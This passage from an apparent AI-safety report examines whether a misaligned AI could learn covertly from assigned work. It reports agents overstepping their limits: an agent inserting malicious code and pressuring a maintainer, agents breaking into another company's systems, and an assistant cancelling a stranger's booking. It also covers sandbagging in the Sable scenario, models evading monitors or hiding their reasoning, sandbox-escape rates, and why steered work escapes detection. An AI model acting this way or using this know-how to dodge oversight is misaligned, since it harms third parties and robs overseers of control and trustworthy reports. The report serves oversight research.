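| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers offered cash prizes for good results. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could write. When the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, had found that giving people information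 was the most effective strategy and that conversations with more checkable claims changed opinions more.

The coaching is the part of the experiment most relevant to learning on the job. Forty-three debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion and what the AI would have said. Their average effect on opinions then rose by only one point, a difference that chance could explain.

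The canvassers may have had too few conversations to learn from. People's answers vary for many reasons besides what a persuader says. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, a test needs about 250 conversations with each of two approaches to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 6,300 with each, or 12,600 in all. A typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations in a whole career. An AI that works for a large company could hold that many in a day, but to learn from them it would need to see the results and combine them across conversations.

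### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

People may not know that they are taking part in such a test. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had run AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. A user who finds a reply convincing gives its writer a mark called a delta. The Decoder reported that the bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

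The bots posed as people including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Critics objected that the users hadn't given informed consent. The university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

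People designed this experiment, so it isn't evidence that an AI would start one itself, but it does suggest that a test on people can look like ordinary conversation. Testing a person may take only a differently worded reply, whereas an extra firing in a tile factory uses clay and kiln time. If a customer service AI could answer a complaint in several equally helpful ways and chose the one that would teach it most for its own ends, that would be steered work, though the customer would see only a helpful answer.

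In the Reddit experiment, users awarded deltas to commenters who changed their minds, which gave an immediate public result. Most conversations don't produce one.

### Why a chat is poor evidence of what people do

An AI may see someone agree with it and never find out whether they acted on its advice. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people acted, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI spent an average of seven minutes trying to persuade some participants to sign a real petition, which required them to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

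Those effects are large, but the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, though it still increased signing by 16.2 points. Signing increased mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who did not.

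An AI that judged its methods by how convinced people sounded might therefore choose poor methods for getting them to act. The correlation between effects on opinion and effects on action was 0.05 across 15 versions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies to compare, a moderate correlation is still possible, so opinions might still weakly predict action.

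Some jobs do show an AI what people did, because sales and fundraising systems record orders and donations. In their contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers. An AI raising money for a real charity would learn which of its appeals brought in donations.

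A misaligned AI would learn less about how long persuasion lasts. When the researchers contacted participants in the opinion experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new donation decision. A plan that depended on people staying persuaded would need follow-up conversations, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

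### Institutions and emergencies

Being able to persuade individuals also may not be enough to control an institution. Among people who at first opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Suppose five officials oppose a proposal, and each has an independent 48% chance of changing sides after talking to an AI. The proposal has about a 46% chance of passing if it needs three votes, but about a 2.5% chance if it needs all five.

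Real officials would probably be harder to persuade than the participants in the experiments, who could change their answers without consequences. An official may have to justify a decision to a lawyer, a manager and the public. Officials also talk to one another, so both the AI's arguments and suspicion could spread among them. Some safeguards don't depend on anyone's opinion. A bank that requires two signatures for a transfer will refuse a request with only one, however convincing it is.

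The experiments could also underestimate an AI's influence. Participants chatted with a stranger for 14 minutes, and people may listen more to an assistant they have relied on for a year. An AI that prepares an organisation's reports could also affect decisions by choosing what to include, without arguing for anything. The experiments provide little evidence about either effect.

Routine work is a particularly poor guide to emergencies. If an AI has seen a manager approve 1,000 ordinary requests without a refusal, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the refusal rate for such requests. The AI can infer almost nothing from this about how the manager would respond to an unusual request during an attack. The manager might telephone a colleague, ask for proof or disconnect the system. The manager also trusted the AI when approving the earlier requests, and an open attempt at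 takeover would destroy that trust.

Some assigned work comes closer to an emergency. An agent that helps repair a major failure sees whom the staff call, which systems they shut down first and how long it takes. Companies also rehearse attacks, and an AI taking notes would see how people plan to respond. An assessor should give this work more weight than thousands of routine approvals, even though staff at a rehearsal know the danger isn't real, and people repairing a failure usually still trust the AI helping them.

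## Whether an AI keeps and pools what it learns on the job

An agent that spends a night helping to repair a major failure may know nothing about it the next morning, because its next session normally starts from the same point as the last. If an AI doesn't retain what it learns, its past jobs don't prepare it for a plan of its own, however many it has done.

### Why exposure is not yet knowledge

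A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model, fix its weights, test it and release it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a model released this way learns nothing from its conversations with users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job leaves its weights unchanged, because training happens in large batches before release.

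An agent also includes the software around the model, which can store information. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how well agents build on earlier jobs, describes learning with the formula (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ), where θ is the model's weights, s is what the software has stored, e is the latest experience, and U is the process that turns experience into an update. If the weights are fixed, only s can change, so the experience is lost unless the software stores something from it.

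A lesson can outlast the moment by five routes:

| Route | How much it carries | Who can read it | Who decides what enters | Use to a later system with different aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one session | Everything in the session, until the software shortens it | Whoever keeps the logs | The employer and the AI | None, once the session ends |
| Saved notes and memory features | Short facts and rules | Whoever can open the store, if it holds text | Mostly the AI, within the software's rules | As useful as to the AI that wrote them |
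| Shared files and code | Whatever the job leaves behind | Colleagues and other agents | The AI and its reviewers | As useful as to the AI that wrote them |
| Further training | Skills as well as facts | Nobody directly, though the developer can read the training data | The developer | Knowledge passes on, but training may also change the aims |
| Published findings | What somebody thought worth publishing | Everyone | Researchers, then the developer who selects training data | Equal for every model that trains on them |

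### The context of one session

Within a session, an agent can use everything it has read and done so far, so it can learn a lot during a long job. In one of the 16-hour tasks that METR measured, an agent could test an idea in the first hour and use the result in the last.

But a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When a job exceeds the limit, the software replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a finding by Zahn and Chana that compaction lost 60% of the facts. If each round lost the same share, about 6% of the facts from the start of a job would remain after three rounds. A good summary would presumably keep the facts that matter to the job, which may not be the ones that matter to a misaligned AI.

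### Saved notes and memory features

Tablan and colleagues tested how much saved notes help AI agents. They work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, but they released their data and code. The agents acted as a bank's customer service staff in 97 simulated tasks and attempted each one four times. An agent had to search about 700 policy documents to find the bank's rules. After each conversation, it received feedback and could save one rule in the form "when this happens, do that".

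Without memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With notes based only on whether it had succeeded or failed, it succeeded in 10.3%. When the feedback after a failure also included the correct actions, it succeeded in 17.0%. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

The improvement came almost entirely from tasks the agent had attempted before. First attempts went about as well as they did without memory, even though an agent that reached a new task late in the first round already had notes from most of the others. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task in the test depended on its own rule. Real jobs may overlap more, but the result is a reason to doubt that notes from ordinary work would help much with a plan involving different situations. The feedback in the test was also always correct, whereas real customers often give late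 or misleading feedback, or none.

The notes did help other models. When Mistral Large read Claude Sonnet 5's notes, its success rate rose to 28.9%, well above what it achieved with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, from 24.8% to 31.4%, when it read notes from the much weaker Mistral Large. A company could therefore replace its model with one from another developer and keep much of what the first had learned, such as rules about a bank's fees, which don't depend on the aims of the model that wrote them.

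Memory systems increasingly let the AI decide what to keep. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which one part of an agent adds, updates or deletes memories while another does the task. The survey treats writing to memory as an action with consequences rather than as passive logging. Assessors should do the same, because an AI that chooses its own notes has some control over what information later sessions will have.

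Employers can inspect these notes more easily than most other products of learning, as long as the notes are in ordinary language. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that future agents may store memories as numbers that people cannot read. If many copies of an agent shared such memories, their overseers could not find out what the copies had learned just by opening a file.

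### How well agents learn from experience in late 2026

Agents can now improve with experience, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot do so reliably over long deployments. It proposes managing their memory better and leaving the underlying model unchanged.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals. Each task consists of five assignments from the same job. In one task, an engineer maintaining a computer chip first lists the repairs it needs, then diagnoses a fault, adapts a repair, checks the chip's security and writes a warning for customers. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next.

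The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and software, keeping the models' weights fixed. The best combination was Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code. Even with one chance to revise after a failure, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five assignments in only 23.3% of the tasks.

These scores are an imperfect measure of memory, because an agent could remember everything and still fail. Each assignment has about 27 requirements on average, with more in later assignments, and an agent fails if it misses any one of them. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to compare the same agents with their memories erased between tasks to find out how much retained knowledge helped. The test did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

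The software surrounding the models made a large difference. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw. The two programs differ in more than memory, so memory may explain only part of the gap. Still, to judge how well a company's agents can build on past work, an assessor needs to know which software they run on as well as which model.

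Pooling more notes can also make an agent worse. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how an agent that uses the same memory for every task can retrieve a programming rule learned from one kind of repair while doing another kind, where the rule does not apply. In the tile factory, a drying rule learned from thick clay would be bad advice for thin tiles if the note didn't mention thickness.

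### Shared files and code

Agents also leave lessons in the work itself. When an agent fixes a bug and adds a test for it, the next agent benefits even if it has no memory feature. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the company's files are also a record of what earlier Claude sessions learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of several Claude Code agents that work on one task and read the same instruction file.

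This route carries a lot of information about one organisation and much less about anything else. Reviewers see what enters, and they would expect most of it to help with the job. But agents can also find ways to share information that nobody intended. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its agents had shared information through an internal system over several weeks.

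### Further training and published findings

Training on records of past work can teach a model skills that would be hard to describe in a note, such as a factory robot's grip. Every copy of the newly trained model then starts with those skills.

Companies have reasons to update a deployed model's weights sparingly. New training can overwrite older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and Tablan and colleagues note that each change to the weights also calls for new safety tests. Forgetting may become easier to manage. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), another survey, reports that models forget less when they train on their own current attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than under older methods. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents another method for retaining knowledge. Some companies already train on deployment data often, so their models don't stay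 fixed after release. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its own model from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

The developer decides which records to use in training and which results to reward. A misaligned AI would therefore influence its successor only indirectly, through the work it produced, and could not count on training to preserve its aims. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares training on deployment data to the way people change in a job. For example, someone who earns more by billing more hours may become less honest about time. Such training could give a well-behaved model a bad aim, or remove one that a model already had.

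Findings spread more slowly but more widely when a laboratory publishes what an AI helped it discover and the paper later enters the training data of many models. The newer models in Epoch AI's test seem to have learned of the human training method this way, though without gaining all the practical skill behind it.

A developer can remove dangerous publications from the training data. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that this offers less protection once agents have good memories, because an agent could read the same material on the job and remember it.

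### Whether the next session would want the same thing

What an AI learns on the job helps a takeover plan only if the lesson survives and some later system wants to carry out the plan. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes a model that has the same harmful aim in most situations from one that has it only in rare situations. The first kind could take a small step in one session to prepare for a larger step in another. The second could do so only if the same rare trigger kept recurring, or if the first session had considerable control over what later sessions would read.

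This requirement is strict for steered work and unassigned experiments, where someone has to choose the test with the plan in mind, but much looser for incidental learning. Suppose one session in 1,000 has a harmful aim. Then ten out of 10,000 sessions would have one, too few to steer much work. But if all 10,000 wrote what they learned to a shared store, those ten could read everything the other 9,990 had honestly recorded. The store would be just as useful to a model that became misaligned only after the notes were complete.

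An AI's aims might also spread by the same routes as its knowledge. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* concedes that current models are "in some sense stateless", since they respond only to their current input, but argues that one session can influence another through shared text. Memory stores and frequent training could later make this easier. The paper's example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. That odd trait spread through public posts, which is very different from a secret plan. Redwood Research considers a dangerous version of this spread quite unlikely for now, because current AIs are not reliable, stealthy or far-sighted enough, but it expects the risk to grow.

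### What pooling adds over 10,000 sessions

Suppose an AI works through 10,000 sessions and makes one useful observation in each. Suppose also that every observation is correct and stays true, and that a later session can find and understand any observation the software has kept. If the software keeps a random 1% of them, a later session can use only about 100 of the 10,000.

The answer depends on how often the observations repeat one another. If each is equally likely to be any of *M* facts, then *n* stored observations contain on average *M* × [1 − (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ] different facts. The next session would start with:

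| | All observations differ | 1,000 possible facts | 100 possible facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% kept | 100 | about 95 | about 63 |
| Full pooling | 10,000 | about 1,000 | 100 |

If nothing repeats, pooling everything yields 100 times as many facts as keeping 1%. If there are only 100 possible facts, it yields only about 1.6 times as many, because the 1% already covers most of them. Routine work probably repeats a good deal, so an assessor should not multiply the number of sessions by what each one teaches.

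Pooling matters more when a plan needs particular facts, as most plans do. Suppose a plan needs 20 specific facts out of the 1,000. With full pooling, the next session has about a 99.9% chance of finding all 20. With a random 1%, it would have about two on average and practically no chance of all 20.

However, a store that holds only 1% would be enough if the AI could choose what went into it. Over 10,000 sessions, each of the 1,000 facts comes up about ten times, and the store's 100 places are more than enough for the 20 facts the plan needs. The sessions would have to recognise those facts, so they would still have to share the aim. Limits on memory size are therefore weaker protection than they look against an AI with a consistent aim, and much better protection against one whose aim appears in one session out of 1,000.

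Repeated observations also help more when each one is unreliable. In the earlier persuasion example, individual responses varied with a standard deviation of 20 points. If an AI tried two approaches equally often and pooled all 10,000 results, it could estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 0.4 points. With only 1% of the results, the standard error would be 4 points, and the AI could easily miss a real difference of 3 points.

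Real systems fall between the last two rows of the table. They keep more than 1% of what seems useful for the job, but notes go out of date, agents fail to look them up, and employers do not normally share their notes with each other.

### How much the Sable story depends on memory

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares narrate a takeover by a fictional AI called Sable as an example of how things could go. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the relevant passages, Sable has a long-term memory more like a person's than a current chatbot's, and it thinks on 200,000 graphics processors at once. The book compares the processors to brains that share memories and what they learn, rather than to people who have to talk to one another.

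In the story, Sable thinks for 16 hours on 200,000 processors, and the book estimates that a human would need about 14,000 years to think as many thoughts. That is about 26 days of human thinking per processor. If the processors could not share what they learned, the run would be more like 200,000 people each thinking alone for 26 days. They could try many ideas in parallel, but none could build on another's results, as a long chain of dependent steps requires. The 14,000-year figure fairly describes Sable's advantage only because the story assumes nearly perfect pooling.

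The book's Sable also uses further training. It expects its developer, a fictional company called Galvanic, to train it on its answers to a set of mathematical problems, so it solves only a few of them and, as it does so, repeats thoughts that it wants future copies to have. Sable thus keeps what it learns during the run, shares it across the processors and passes it on to the next version.

AI in Context, a video channel run by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute film. The film's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to a list of the changes. The film drops the long-term memory to keep the story simple. It also replaces the single shared mind with many separate copies, partly to make Sable resemble current models. AI in Context argues that more capable versions of existing technology might therefore be enough to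 create a dangerous situation, without a major breakthrough in design.

That may be right, but the film's Sable also retains what it learns, by fine-tuning its own weights (running further training on itself). The book assumes an AI with an unusually good memory, while the film assumes one that can change its own weights, which at present is normally the developer's decision. An assessor could check the second assumption by asking who at the company can start a training run, and whether any of its AI agents can.

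## Whether turning assigned work to another purpose would be noticed

When a misaligned AI keeps what it learns from its assigned work, the people overseeing it might notice what the learning is for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls an AI system monitorable to the extent that people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Overseers may need to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. Running an unassigned experiment is an unauthorised action, and steering assigned work toward another purpose is an unsanctioned strategy. Learning incidentally from assigned work is neither, because the AI is doing exactly what people asked.

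### What each kind of learning leaves behind

| Kind of learning | What it leaves | What an overseer would need | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental learning | A finished job | A list of what each job teaches | The AI did its job |
| Steered work | A pattern of choices among acceptable options | The rejected options, the AI's reasons, and the choices others would make | Habit, or a good reason that nobody wrote down |
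| Unassigned experiment | Costs, orders, logs and odd results | A plan of the work to compare them with | A mistake, or an overeager attempt to finish the task |

Monitoring can't detect incidental learning, because an AI with good aims would leave the same records. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Of these, only the audit could catch a misaligned AI that never departs from its task, because auditors examine the model itself for worrying tendencies. If a model is later found to be misaligned, investigators can still use a list of its past jobs. For example, a bank whose computers it maintained for a year would know which passwords and procedures to change.

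Steering leaves a pattern in an AI's choices, but an overseer has to know which aim to compare the pattern with. Suppose that 15 times in a year, the factory's AI has to choose between two equally good sets of trials, and it always picks the one that teaches it more about flowerpots. An AI choosing at random would do that in about one year out of 32,768. This is strong evidence of steering if the overseer suspected an interest in flowerpots before looking at the choices. An overseer who didn't know what the AI wanted and compared its choices with 1,000 possible aims would have about a 3% chance of finding a perfect match by luck. After only five choices, about 31 of the 1,000 aims would match by luck.

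A weaker preference takes longer to detect. If the AI chose the flowerpot option 60% of the time, an overseer who already suspected flowerpots would need about 150 choices to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Most employers also don't have the necessary records, because they keep the trials they ran and discard the alternatives they considered.

Even an AI with no hidden aim doesn't choose at random. GPT-5 repeatedly requested new ingredients at Ginkgo, but as far as anyone knows, it had no hidden interest in enzymes. It would be fairer to compare an AI's choices with what other models and experienced engineers would pick from the same options than with random choice.

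An employer can also make steering less useful without detecting it. If the AI has to submit two acceptable plans and a manager picks one by coin toss, the AI gets the plan it prefers half the time. The factory loses nothing if the plans are equally good, but someone still has to judge whether both are acceptable.

Unassigned experiments are easiest to notice in a factory or laboratory, because they use supplies that people count, and a manager can compare the scheduled work with the supplies used. On a computer, an extra test may cost a fraction of a cent and run among thousands of legitimate ones, so an overseer would have to look for it in the logs rather than the bills.

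People also have to react to what they see. GPT-5's overfilled plate at Ginkgo was an accident, but it shows that an odd design can reach the machines before anybody objects.

### Why false alarms matter

Suppose an overseer screens a million work sessions, and one in 10,000 contains an unassigned experiment or work steered to another purpose. The screen flags 90% of those sessions, but also 1% of the rest.

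| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With misuse | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | about 9,999 |

Only about one flag in 112 is genuine. If each flag took an hour, one investigator would need more than five years to check them all. Nobody would notice the misuse from the total number of flags either. The screen would produce about 10,000 flags, give or take 100, with no misuse at all, and the misuse would add only 89.

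In general, if a share *p* of sessions contains misuse, and the screen flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the innocent ones, the chance that a flag is genuine is *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. For half the flags to be genuine in this example, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one innocent session in 11,000. That rate would be very hard to achieve for steered work, where the misuse is the choice of an acceptable option.

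Checking the flagged sessions a second time would help a lot if the second check's errors were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would leave 81 genuine flags and about 100 false ones. But an innocent choice that looks strange to one reviewer will probably look strange to another, so the second check would work better if it used different evidence. If the first reviewer read the AI's notes, the second could count the tiles.

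False alarms take up the investigator's time and can also halt honest work. An employer who stops every flagged experiment will stop about 111 honest ones for each one that deserved it, and will be tempted to switch the screen off.

### Every experiment as a chance of discovery

titotal, whose estimates for the nanobot plan appeared earlier, is more optimistic about detection. If an AI cannot calculate its whole plan in advance, then by titotal's account the plan takes longer, the AI makes mistakes, and every experiment is another chance for somebody to discover it. An AI that needed its own laboratory would have to buy property, hire people and invent a cover story. Any of these could go wrong, perhaps because a suspicious janitor reports what is going on. Testing a weapon on people would cause deaths, which are hard to hide from anyone looking for them.

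An AI could be noticed even if it only thought about a secret plan. titotal imagines a model that secretly spends half its computing power thinking about proteins. It would do its assigned work worse than a rival model with no such plan, so engineers would delete it or try to find out why it was so slow. titotal concludes that monitoring for AI experiments could be a crucial cause in AI safety, possibly with other powerful AIs doing the monitoring.

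If each experiment carries a real risk of being noticed, running more of them makes discovery much more likely. If people have a chance *r* of noticing each experiment, independently of the others, their chance of noticing at least one of *n* is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. One step of the five-step plan discussed earlier needed 143 flawless trials. With *r* at 2%, an AI running those trials would have about a 94% chance of being caught. If the step allowed retries and needed only seven trials, the chance would be about 13%.

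But most of titotal's examples involve an AI working for itself. In assigned work, the employer has already bought the building and hired the staff, and the cover story is true. If that reduced *r* to one in 10,000, the 143 trials would carry only a 1.4% risk of discovery. For incidental learning, *r* is zero, so the number of experiments makes no difference. Steered work also wouldn't slow the AI down in the way titotal describes, because the employer gets an equally good result at the same cost.

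Two things still support titotal's view here. First, logs last, so an experiment that nobody questions in March can still be discovered in September, and investigators who discover one may then review everything the same model has done. Second, the AI has to estimate *r* itself, and while it may know how its employer checks the stockroom, it is much less likely to know what would make a particular chemist curious.

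Both of dankrad's precautions work without knowing anyone's motive. Keeping AI out of biotechnology laboratories is the only suggestion so far that deals with incidental learning, because it keeps the AI from doing the work it would learn from. The worldwide warning system for technologies needed in a takeover would also detect human groups working on them.

Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the technologies in advance. That is easier for dangerous biology than for an invention nobody has thought of, and an AI's plan to persuade people or break into computers may need no unusual equipment. Keeping AI out of laboratories would also mean giving up some of the research people want from it, and laboratories are increasingly adopting it.

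### How far dual-purpose work can hide a plan

Dual-purpose experiments can look the same whatever the motive. A protein measurement, for example, gives the same number whether the aim is to design a drug or to cause harm. If this were true of every test a harmful plan needed, monitoring an AI's tests would be pointless.

Whether anyone would notice the other purpose depends on how many innocent projects would want the same test. Suppose that, before looking at an AI's work, an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it has a hidden aim. The assessor then sees the AI do something and estimates how many times more likely an AI with that aim would be to do it than an innocent one. Multiplying the original odds by that number gives the new odds. The multipliers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

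| What the AI is doing | How much more common with the hidden aim | Chance of a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Getting better at designing experiments | Equally common | 0.01% |
| Working in the field the plan depends on | 3 times | 0.03% |
| Measuring a component the plan needs | 100 times | about 1% |
| Running a test that hardly anyone else needs | 100,000 times | about 91% |

The reply is right about the cases at the top of the table, because every employer wants an AI that designs good experiments, but it is wrong about those at the bottom. A tile factory has many reasons to study wet clay but none to make a round container with a drainage hole. A manager who found one would have reason to ask what it was for, even without statistical evidence.

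Whether a particular plan would be noticed depends on how much of it the AI could complete before it had to do work that pointed to its real purpose. There is reason to think a plan involving a new physical weapon would require such work, because a trial realistic enough to be informative has few other purposes. People who develop defences also run dangerous tests, but few laboratories do this work, so overseers could ask each of them for a reason every time. An AI that stopped at general biology would avoid being asked, but its plan would then depend on steps it had never tried.

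In software and security work, by contrast, a very specific and dangerous test can be routine. Companies pay people to attack their own systems, and Anthropic assigned Claude to look for the flaw in HAWK. Whether an attack is legitimate often depends on whose system it is and who gave permission, so an overseer who looks only at the technique will miss the difference. Covert tests of persuasion are even harder to notice, because sales departments routinely test what makes people agree to things, and the wording need not be unusual.

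The reply is therefore strongest for plans that rely on knowledge of computers and people. It is weakest for plans that need unfamiliar physical devices, which require the most slow testing and whose tests would look most out of place.

### What overseers can currently see

If an AI steered its assigned work toward another purpose, the best evidence would be its own reasoning. Its actions show which trials it chose, but only its reasoning could show why. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically use one AI to monitor another by reviewing both the second AI's actions and the text in which it plans them.

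A test inside Anthropic suggests how valuable that text can be. According to METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks at the company playing a misbehaving AI and defeated the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that defeating the software would be very hard for the models of the time, which had to do such planning in writing.

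That protection is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes a mathematics test in which models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take six. An AI that can solve such problems without visible reasoning might also be able to compare two sets of kiln trials that way, although nobody tested that.

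Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning, though doing so over tens of thousands of words is still difficult for them. As 凤凰网 notes, researchers had explicitly told the models to do this, and AISI gives no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model in the test, whose developer AISI didn't name. The Mythos 5.2 figure excludes the 64% of its total runs in which it refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandboxes, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught almost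 every escape that required the most complicated actions.

These tests concern plainly forbidden acts, which a monitor has some chance of recognising. Steered work would be harder for the same monitor to detect, since each action is permitted. However, the models had been instructed to escape, so the results show what a model can do if it tries. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models up to July, Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that an unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely. It also listed ways it might be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that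 the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version lowered their opinion of its monitoring.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For judging covert learning, the reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict itself. If a model is safe because it can't yet do much, that reassurance lasts only until it can do more, and learning on the job is one way it could become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)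 came to a similar mixed conclusion in November. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Agents that exceeded their tasks in 2026

AI agents went beyond their assigned work several times in 2026, and people noticed, though often late. In July, AISI was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions across 122 runs with seven models, all in just ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured a volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

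The conditions were unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. Some instructions were also faulty, but in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this test and found out because its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it has since tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests. These measures are suited to actions that cross a boundary, but would do little against an agent that stayed within the boundary and chose its tests carefully.

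OpenAI's researchers were slow to discover that their agents were sharing information. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the researchers deleted the agents' shared messages while dealing with a server failure, without knowing the messages existed. The agents later broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. People reconstructed all this from records only after the break-in.

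The same article describes a much smaller case. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a popular fitness class and then to move him up the waiting list. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to cancel a stranger's place.

In each of these cases, a person set the goal and the agent found its own way of reaching it. Breaking rules to finish a task is different from using the task to gather knowledge for a hidden aim. The gym assistant learned how the booking system worked in order to get its user into a class, although that knowledge could be misused. Even deceiving people does not prove that an agent has a hidden aim. Mythos 5 behaved in ways that AISI considered potentially deceptive, but it did so to complete the challenge it had been given.

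The hardest case to classify involves agents that really were gathering information. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) examined reports that OpenAI's agents had probed the websites of the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. The investigators, who work for a security company, used only public data and took 48 hours. They found that the agents had apparently been researching health and trade statistics, possibly as part of a test, and had gone past the limits of their sandbox when they couldn't get the figures. An overseer who saw only an agent collecting government data without permission might well suspect a secret purpose, even though the agent was looking for data that somebody had asked for.

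Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive information, because some of the records were missing. Logs may therefore not always let people check afterwards what agents did.

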